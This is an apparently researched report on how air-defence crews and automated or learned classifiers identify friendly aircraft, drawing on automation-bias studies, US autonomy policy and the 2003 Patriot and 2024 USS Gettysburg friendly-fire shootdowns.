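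At twice the speed, the crew has 10 seconds and can make only the first two checks. Both use the same radar and interrogator that produced the label, so they can reveal a misreading but may repeat an equipment error. The checks most likely to expose such an error, comparing another unit's sensors and hearing a friendly voice on the radio, are also the slowest. A display can save some time by showing why the software applied its label. An operator who sees "Hostile: no Mode 5 reply, outside corridor" instead of only a red symbol knows what to check. If the display also showed that the interrogator had sent no challenge in the past minute, the operator could send one by pressing a button.

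Even with a good display, the operator has to notice that something needs checking. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, studied this after the Royal Air Force became concerned about radar operators who missed signals late in a watch. Participants watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of these in the first half hour and about a quarter in the next, which suggests that the risk in a four-hour watch rises well before the last hour. Air-defence crews have more varied work than Mackworth's participants, but they may also wait much longer for a track that needs checking.

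People also monitor a machine less closely when it has always worked. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. Participants caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied during the session, but 33% when its reliability stayed constant. Those who had only the engines to watch caught nearly all of these faults. The lapses therefore came from dividing attention between a seemingly dependable machine and other work, as a battery crew also does when handling radio calls, chat messages and dozens of tracks.

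Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students complete a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and the instruments, others with the instruments alone. The instruments were always right. At six points the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to these events 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time even though the instruments contradicted it.

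Both errors have counterparts in air defence. An operator may miss a friendly reply because the system gave no alert, or may approve firing at a track labelled hostile even though its climb and speed do not fit the label. The percentages cannot be applied to missile crews, because students in a laboratory have neither a crew's training nor its fear of being hit. Adding a second person does not reliably prevent these errors. In later experiments by the same group, two-person crews made about as many of them as people working alone.

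In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and offered them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to be slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew most. This suggests that a short familiarisation course could increase over-reliance, although the participants were members of the public and were not under attack.

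Training and custom also affect how crews use similar automation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared Patriot with Aegis and concluded that the Army relied more on the automated system, while the Navy built its procedures more around the crew's control. Neither approach removes the danger, because operators can introduce errors as well as correct the computer's. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes misread accurate data and shot down an airliner.

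### How a learned model handles a missing reply

People chose the rules and scores described so far. A machine-learned model derives its own from examples. Developers supply records of past or simulated tracks labelled with the correct identities, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match those identities. The model can use patterns too complicated for a written rule, such as small differences in how two types of aircraft turn, but it still needs some way to represent a missing IFF reply.

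Developers sometimes fill a gap in the data with a typical value. If 90% of the aircraft in the records replied, this would make a silent contact look almost like one that had answered. Entering a zero for every missing reply makes a contact that did not answer three challenges look the same as one that was never challenged. A better input has separate values for "not challenged", "challenged without a reply", "invalid reply" and "interrogator fault", along with the number of challenges and the time of the last one. The model can then learn that silence is weak evidence of hostility when every known friend in the same direction has also gone silent.

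Even with well-designed inputs, a model depends on its examples, and silent friends are rare in normal operations. Those with battle damage are rarer still. In a hypothetical test set of 9,000 friendly tracks and 1,000 enemies, with 40 of the friends silent, a model that labels every silent friend hostile and gets everything else right would be 99.6% accurate. Because overall accuracy can be this high when the model fails on all the cases that matter most here, developers need to report results for silent friends separately.

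A perfect result on such a small group would also be weak evidence that the error rate is low. If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 40 silent friendly aircraft, that limit is about 7%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the model would have to make no mistakes on around 300 such aircraft, and these would have to resemble the ones a crew will meet in war.

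A model trained on crews' past identifications may learn the assumption of hostility from them. Suppose 100 silent contacts include 60 friends and 40 enemies, and crews following a strict identification matrix recorded all the enemies and half of the friends as hostile. The model would learn from these records that 70% of silent contacts are hostile, when the true share is 40%. It would still score well if tested on the same records. Developers can avoid this only by establishing what each contact was, for example from flight logs, and leaving unlabelled any they cannot identify.

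### When the model's confidence is wrong

A model is well calibrated if, among the contacts it rates 90% likely to be enemies, nine in ten are. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the image-recognition networks of the time were often overconfident. Much of the error disappeared when they divided a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on a separate set of examples, before converting them into probabilities. This correction depends on new cases resembling those examples. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found that calibration worsened as the data moved further from the training set, including for models that had been well calibrated at the start.

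A changed mix of traffic is one way for this to happen. Developers often train on equal numbers of friends and enemies so that the model sees enough of both. Suppose such a model rates a silent contact 90% likely to be an enemy, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the actual traffic is 95% friendly. If each group still looks the same as it did in training, a simple correction works:

new odds = model's odds × (actual odds of an enemy ÷ training odds of an enemy)

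= 9 × (1/19 ÷ 1) = 0.47

The chance of an enemy is then 32%, so a display showing "90% hostile" would be badly misleading. The correction needs an estimate of the current mix of aircraft, which can change during a raid. It also fails if the aircraft within a group have changed. For example, if an allied force arrives without Mode 5, friendly aircraft fail to reply more often than before, and adjusting for the number of friends does not account for that.

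Models also need to be able to withhold an identity. A classifier whose only outputs are "friend" and "enemy" has to divide 100% between them, even for an object unlike anything in its training data. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, set out the theory of giving a classifier a third option, to reject a case as too uncertain. Applied to air defence, let p be the probability of an enemy, S the cost of labelling a friend hostile, M the cost of labelling an enemy friendly, and D the cost of waiting for more evidence. "Unknown" is the best output when

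D ÷ M < p < 1 − D ÷ S

If S is 100, M is 50 and D is 5, the model should return "unknown" for any probability between 10% and 95%. Waiting becomes more dangerous as the aircraft approaches, so D rises. At D = 20 the range shrinks to between 40% and 80%, and when D exceeds about 33 it disappears. A fixed confidence threshold therefore cannot be right for both a distant contact and one seconds from the ship. The formula also assumes that waiting will bring useful evidence, but if no other sensor can see the aircraft, the system may get only another missing reply.

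An "unknown" output also has to lead to a suitable action. It should indicate whether the evidence is limited, the sources conflict or the object is unfamiliar, because each calls for a different check. The weapons order has to keep the crew from firing while they check, because under weapons free they may fire on an "unknown" contact just as they would on a "hostile" one.

### What armed forces have put into use

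*Defining Autonomy* (2026), by two researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that automatic target recognition had become routine in Ukraine. This software picks out likely targets in a drone's sensor data. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines feeds from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and allied intelligence. It also includes friend-or-foe identification and a record of whose drone is where. That record offers another way to recognise a friendly drone that does not answer, but only if the drone's unit has reported it.

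According to CSIS, nobody had yet fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission without a link to an operator, though Russia's V2U came closest. The Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal programme in March 2026. Maven is working software, but it was built for intelligence and targeting and does not track all friendly forces in real time. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control was at the prototype contract stage. These programmes show that armed forces use AI to find and sort targets, mostly on the ground, but not how often a learned model would mistake a silent friendly aircraft for an enemy.

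### What US policy requires

The United States has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it does not define "appropriate".

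The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may first find, track, identify and prioritise them. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode is semi-autonomous by this definition, even when the computer has labelled the target hostile. In automatic mode, it is closer to what the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which people must be able to stop before it does unacceptable damage.

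New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The 2023 text exempts supervised systems used for local defence of bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes are the traditional examples. The defensive systems that give a person the least time to correct a mistaken identification can therefore avoid the highest level of review, though they must still meet the requirements for testing, training and human judgement.

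On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending on 24 July. The deadline was 3 September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 wording.

Sources also disagree about whether the human-judgement requirement had survived until then. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" it. But on 17 July, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) described the requirement as existing policy, and the June order to rewrite the directive makes little sense if the January memo had already replaced it. More likely,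 the memo changed the Pentagon's priorities and left the directive in force.

Members of Congress have proposed making parts of the policy law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. Covered systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, provide enough data for monitoring, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. If a friendly aircraft seemed not to reply, the system's records could show whether the software had received no reply, failed to send a challenge or lost the reply. Reports of near misses would give developers some of the examples they lack. The draft gives much of the testing to DOT&E, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

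The proposals differ on how far the rules should reach beyond the weapon. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons to strike them. That would cover a network that could order a launch without a person, but it would not clearly cover one that only sends a hostile label to a crew. In a June letter to the Pentagon, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations. The last category includes cases where a person gives the order to fire but has had no time to question the identity on the screen.

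## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard. Between those dates, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery whose radar was tracking it.

Both Patriot crews believed they were firing at a missile. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Their task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Engaging an unidentified aircraft was outside that task, but crews might have to fire within seconds at an aircraft that looked like a missile on the screen.

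### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The most detailed public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board examined the aircraft's data recorder and wreckage and took evidence from British and American witnesses.

Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were flying the second of a pair of Tornados from Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Before they started the engines, ground staff tested the aircraft's encrypted IFF and found it working. On the way back from their mission over Iraq, the crew completed the usual checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the correct positions. Main, the pilot, then began the descent toward the base.

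A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The descending Tornado matched the computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile and appeared on the screen as one, heading directly toward the battery. The Tornado did not reply to an IFF challenge. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at one in self-defence, so they launched. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, at 02:48 local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), and killed both men instantly.

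Published accounts disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The board put it at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, gives less than 10 seconds. Hawley uses the figure to show how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, although this track was classified as an anti-radiation missile. He does not explain where the interval begins. The figures may measure different things, such as the time available before the last chance to fire and the time the crew took. The board's figure is the better estimate of the time available because the board investigated this case in detail.

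A crew with a minute and the necessary radios could have made all four checks in the earlier 45-second example, but a crew with ten seconds could have checked only its own equipment.

### What the British board blamed

The board listed eight contributory factors, and only one of them was a fault in the aircraft.

The misidentification began with the Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, which is common to every real anti-radiation missile and every friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. If the crew took the missing reply as confirmation of the symbol on the screen, they were counting evidence the system had already used.

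The board concluded that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to prevent a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as a missile. The crew obeyed the rules, which relied on the system's classification and provided no independent check on it.

Firing doctrine discouraged waiting, and the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This is reasonable against a real anti-radiation missile, because a crew that hesitates could lose its radar and be killed. But the board found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The crew's training had also concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or recognising false alarms. The Register (2004) quoted a description of the American troops as "inexperienced",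 but the board considered the crew fully trained and criticised the content of the training.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay to a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The board believed that this picture would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

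The poor connection may also explain why the battery lacked a second means of identification, the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. A Mode 1 reply could have saved the aircrew if only the encrypted part of the transponder had failed, but the transponder could not have replied at all if it had lost power completely. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any IFF challenge during the mission, which makes a complete failure more plausible.

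The board thought a power supply failure was the most likely reason the IFF did not reply. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, deliberately or by accident. Some power failures produced no cockpit warning, so the crew could set every switch correctly and still not know that the transponder had no power. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault that night. But without a record of a successful reply, the lack of a logged fault did not show that the IFF was working after take-off.

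The two men did not know about the fault, so they could not use the procedures for returning without IFF. The board also found that the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading. ZG710 still followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. Under the procedural identification described earlier, this would be evidence that an aircraft not answering IFF was friendly, but a Patriot crew that believes it is tracking a missile has little reason to compare the track with a return route.

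The planners who wrote those return procedures did not account for the location of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles. An American-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's batteries. Liaison staff connected the two, but the board still found a breakdown in planning and communication.

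### The American explanation

US Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, published a much shorter explanation that month. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure in the Tornado's transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence, had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, and had not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline.

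The two inquiries agree that the aircraft did not reply and that the crew followed the rules. Central Command treated the crew's compliance as largely settling the question of fault, whereas the British board treated the rules as part of the cause. The published evidence supports the British board's broader explanation. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, so the transponder failure was necessary but not sufficient. A short delay would probably have saved the aircraft too, and tighter missile criteria or a better air picture might have. The American explanation leads mainly to repairing transponders, but transponders will sometimes fail however well an air force maintains them.

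A British coroner reached a similar view in October 2006, calling Williams's death "entirely avoidable" (BBC News, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*, 2006).

### An F-16 fires on a Patriot battery

On Monday 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* carried this account from a Central Command spokesman the next day, though FlightGlobal (2004) dates the incident to 25 March. A newspaper account quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003) reported that the battery had apparently prepared to fire.

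The Defense Science Board counts this as the third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot, and describes it as an attack on a battery that the pilot believed to be an enemy missile system. None of these accounts mentions an IFF challenge or reply, so there is no basis for saying that the F-16's transponder failed. In any case, IFF lets a battery check whether an aircraft is friendly, but it does not tell a pilot whose radar is tracking the aircraft. The pilot had to judge from the radar's behaviour, and a radar that locks on looks like one about to guide a missile.

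Other pilots faced the same uncertainty. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the historian Lambeth, who reports that "more than a few" aircrews released chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. They had good reason to be afraid after a Patriot shot down the Tornado. The F-16 incident shows that one mistaken identification can lead to another, because a pilot who no longer trusts friendly batteries may treat their radars as a threat.

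### The loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18

On 2 April, two F/A-18Cs were flying south after a bombing mission, back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was flying one of them. Their route crossed the Karbala Gap, a narrow approach to Baghdad where a Patriot battalion was protecting advancing American troops. Commanders expected Iraq to attack there with chemical weapons, so the crews were on high alert.

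The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts Central Command's summary of the events. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made all three groups "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain why the jet had looked like a missile.

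The three reports of the same object were not independent, so together they were weaker evidence than they seemed. Both batteries used the same type of radar and software, so a fault in the radar or the software could affect both, and the command centre relied on what the batteries sent it. The same problem arises when two units count one unanswered IFF challenge as two pieces of evidence.

According to CNA, a research organisation that analyses military operations, an E-3 early-warning aircraft had tracked both jets and reported them as friendly (CNA, 2018). The Patriot system also tracked them but classified them as unknown, and it never matched its tracks to the E-3's. It then misclassified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile. The operator had not been monitoring the available information, including the friendly identification, and did not examine the track before giving the order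 that led to the launch.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, apparently so that they could check a target again before firing. Hawley writes that the tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

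Hawley also disagrees with the other accounts about what was on the screen. He writes that no missile existed and that investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor flew toward the false track, switched on its seeker, and detected White's aircraft instead.

| Account | What the crews took for a missile | How the launch happened | What is known about IFF |
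|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command, as reported by The Washington Post | White's aircraft | The command centre ordered two missiles launched | Not mentioned |
| CNA | The lead F/A-18 | An order to make the launchers operational set off automatic fire | An E-3 had reported the jets as friendly, but Patriot held them as unknown |
| Hawley | A false track caused by interference | An order to make the launchers ready set off automatic fire | Not mentioned |

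The disagreement affects how much IFF could have helped. If the track was White's aircraft, a friendly identification already existed in the wider air-defence network but failed to reach the right track in the Patriot system. This is a failure of the last link in the earlier four-link calculation, attaching the answer to the track and displaying it. If the track was false, there was nothing there to reply. A valid reply from White's aircraft would have appeared at the aircraft's own position, and the "missile" would still have been on the screen. In that case, the missing reply was not evidence, and the crew needed a way to test whether the object existed.

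None of these accounts reports a failure of White's transponder. They also don't describe whether the Patriot batteries challenged the aircraft or, if they did, what reply they received. It would therefore be wrong to treat this shootdown as a second case of the fault that affected the Tornado.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation, offers evidence that more time would have helped. Riggs travelled with the battalion involved and, before the war, saw its crews nearly fire at a Navy F/A-18 in Kuwait, until an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. He also saw false missile tracks appear on the battalion's screens. The Army later acknowledged in an internal briefing that a battery in Jordan had seen similar tracks before the invasion and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

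Riggs relies on unnamed sources for the shootdown itself. They told him that the operators could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, officers at another battery saw the second F/A-18's classification change from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile and received an order to launch. They had more time, examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the radar of the battery that had fired at White's aircraft showed 15 apparent missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers did not trust the system and did not fire.

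These details need some caution, because Riggs's sources also told him that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, whereas the British board found that it had appeared as an anti-radiation missile. The sources said that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which would help explain why the accounts of White's death conflict. Still, the story of the second F/A-18 fits the British board's finding that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado.

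An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crew had done what the Army trained it to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

### The Defense Science Board's figures

The Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance between August 2003 and June 2004. Its full report is classified, but the summary it published in January 2005 was favourable overall. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Any change that made crews slower to fire would therefore have to keep Patriot effective against ballistic missiles, its main target.

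The problem was that friendly aircraft far outnumbered the nine enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and the coalition deployed some 60 Patriot fire units (a fire unit is a battery's radar, control station and launchers). The board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1 and estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A system that recognised every real missile but mistook one sortie in 2,000 for a missile would report about 20 false missiles along with the nine real ones. Most of its missile warnings would be wrong, even though it classified 99.95% of friendly sorties correctly.

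The board identified three shortfalls. It concluded that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF of the time, had "performed very poorly", and noted that many training exercises had already shown this. The members were puzzled that the problem had never gained enough support for a lasting fix. The Patriot's classification criteria used a missing reply as evidence of a missile. This evidence was weak if many friendly aircraft failed to reply, but the board's summary gives no failure rate, so readers cannot calculate how strong it was in 2003.

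The second shortfall was the lack of a shared air picture. The board found that Patriot, Aegis ships and early-warning aircraft did not yet have the communication links or the means of matching tracks that this required, and that a battery could be "very much alone". Military planners had tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged data and agreed on which track was which. The finding applies to both shootdowns, since one battery lacked its communications equipment and the other's battalion failed to match its tracks to a friendly identification that was available.

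The third concerned how crews used the system. Patriot was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board considered this design suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly matched to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control over major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing Mode 4 and setting up safe return corridors. According to CNA, planners had not set up any such corridors in the area where White died.

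The board expected future wars to be harder, with Patriot engaging missiles and aircraft at the same time. More operator control would then conflict with the need to fire quickly, and the public summary does not set out how crews should balance the two.

### The Army's study of its own crews

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain what had made the shootdowns possible. He worried that operators had not been vigilant, had not understood what their screens showed, and had trusted the automation completely. Hawley and colleagues spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing specialists, and watching Patriot training and operations.

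In his 2007 review, Hawley calculates that 18% of engagements by American Patriot units were fratricides. The figure is correct, but it is a poor forecast of how often Patriot would hit friendly aircraft in another war, because it comes from only two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements. The rate would have been three in 12, or 25%, if the southern battery had also fired on the second F/A-18, and one in ten if the Tornado crew had waited and the system had reclassified the aircraft. If the 11 engagements are treated as independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 52%.

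Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one per 20,000. This is the average risk to a coalition aircraft per flight, including the many flights that never came near a Patriot battery. The 18% is the share of decisions to fire that were wrong. Despite its large uncertainty, it is more relevant to someone deciding how far to trust a Patriot launch recommendation.

The study traced the crews' mistakes to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but the developers had not fully corrected the problem, and crews' training and procedures did not reflect it. As engineers automated more of the system, operators went from controlling engagements to supervising them, but the Army still trained them mainly in fixed drills and put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. According to Hawley, the Army's own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot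 was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

The British described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, which is compatible with this finding. The crew had completed the Army's training, but it had not prepared them to question a false missile warning that seemed plausible.

The laboratory's main recommendations were to reconsider the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers made the final decision instead of simply accepting what the system proposed, and to develop more expert crews and command teams. It later set out training built around active thinking and deliberate practice instead of drills alone. The Defense Science Board also wanted exercises to include confusing situations and surprises.

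The study is limited as evidence because it reconstructed two incidents after the fact and did not compare crews trained in different ways. Hawley had also warned the Army about automation in 1992, and the shootdowns appeared to confirm his view. But the British board, the US Army board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training or trust in the system, so the findings are less likely to reflect only his opinion.

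### What changed, and whether it worked

After White's death, the Air Force took the strongest immediate measure. It barred Patriot units from firing on their own authority, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for every engagement. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get such permission against a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The batteries fired no more missiles, and the rule prevented further mistaken launches. Iraq also launched no more missiles that they could have engaged, so nobody learned whether crews could still stop an attack under the rule. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions remained in force.

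The head of RAF Strike Command recommended two measures to address the Tornado's fault. Every aircraft would test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and engineers would modify the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. Both measures address gaps, because ZG710 had passed its ground check and its crew received no warning. A test after take-off would not catch a transponder that failed later in the flight, but the new warning should. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way, but it gave no results.

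The US Army developed new Patriot software, PDB-6, to correct many of the problems from the war. It also tried a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. This was meant to move the firing decision from two people in a battery's truck to a larger team with a better air picture, but the team would help only if it could assemble that picture before the time to fire ran out.

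The Army tested both in 2006. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side, reports that simulated fratricides and the conditions behind them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". This is direct evidence that the first round of changes had not solved the problem, but it does not show how much the new software helped. The test crews had not reached the required standard in training, so poor results could reflect the crews, the software or both. The Army's evaluators also concluded that operators needed more training for PDB-6 than they were getting, but the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems seen in the test.

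By 2017, the Army had added further oversight to the decision to fire and included situations like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors encouraged trainees to question the system's classifications and taught them how to check. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. But training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

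The Army has also worked to give its units a shared picture of the airspace. Its Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) combines data from different radars and lets a battery fire at a target that another unit is tracking. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, a 2026 opinion article, reports that IBCS has entered full-rate production and that Poland uses it to run its air defences. The article also cites a strong record in flight tests with Patriot and other systems. Those tests show that the network can coordinate sensors and interceptors against a target. To find out whether IBCS would have prevented the shootdown of ZG710, the Army would also need to fly friendly aircraft with failed transponders through the test area and count how often crews held fire.

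## The USS Gettysburg shootdown and the losses of 2026

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. As in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the crew thought it was firing at missiles. The Navy later disclosed several faults in the ship's identification equipment. Much less is public about the four American fighters apparently lost to friendly fire in 2026, three over Kuwait in March and one near the Strait of Hormuz in December.

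The Navy released its investigation of the Gettysburg incident on 4 December 2025. It is 152 pages long, according to Marine Corps Times. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* describes it as the most heavily redacted of four investigations into the deployment of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, weak backup aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group (the carrier and its escorts). The summary does not mention IFF, but the equipment faults appear in passages of the investigation that journalists quoted.

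### The hours before the launch

The Truman had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to take over operations against the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that was attacking shipping and warships there. Gettysburg followed on 18 December. The cruiser directed air defence for the strike group but took no part in planning the group's first attack on Houthi targets. Its crew therefore began the night knowing less about the friendly flights than their job required.

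Marine Corps Times puts the shots at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Coordinated Universal Time on 21 December, which was 2:25 and 2:26 a.m. on 22 December in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts the first shot shortly before 2 a.m. local time. The half-hour difference does not affect the order of events.

The strike aircraft took off at about 5 p.m. Zulu. An hour later the Link 16 data link failed and stayed down until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected, so the strike group reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise concerns.

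The cruiser's crew had good reason to expect another cruise missile. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes a US official as saying that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that there were reports of more drones in the air. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that the ships and aircraft had been defending the force for several hours.

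As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers aboard Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. A new watch took over in the Combat Information Center, where the crew tracks and fights air battles. The cruiser's helicopter was also landing, so its main radar had to run at reduced coverage until shortly before the ship fired. An E-2D early-warning aircraft was having trouble with its radar. Two Super Hornets heading for the carrier now appeared on the cruiser's displays as "unknown".

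That label did not protect them once the crew took them for cruise missiles, because American doctrine normally lets a unit directly threatened by a missile fire even at weapons tight. The public accounts do not give the weapons order in force that night, so it is unclear from them which rule permitted the shots. They do attribute the decision to fire to the captain, which means the ship was not engaging automatically.

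A carrier's own jets must fly toward it to land, which makes their course resemble an attacker's. The wartime presumption that aircraft near a carrier are hostile is therefore most dangerous to friendly aircraft when they are returning.

### From the first missile to the cease-fire

At 11:25 p.m., Gettysburg launched a Standard Missile-2 (SM-2), a long-range anti-aircraft missile, at the first Super Hornet. The jet was carrying fuel for other aircraft and was coming in to land. Its pilot and weapon systems officer saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone. The missile then turned toward them, and they ejected before it struck. Rescuers recovered both from the water.

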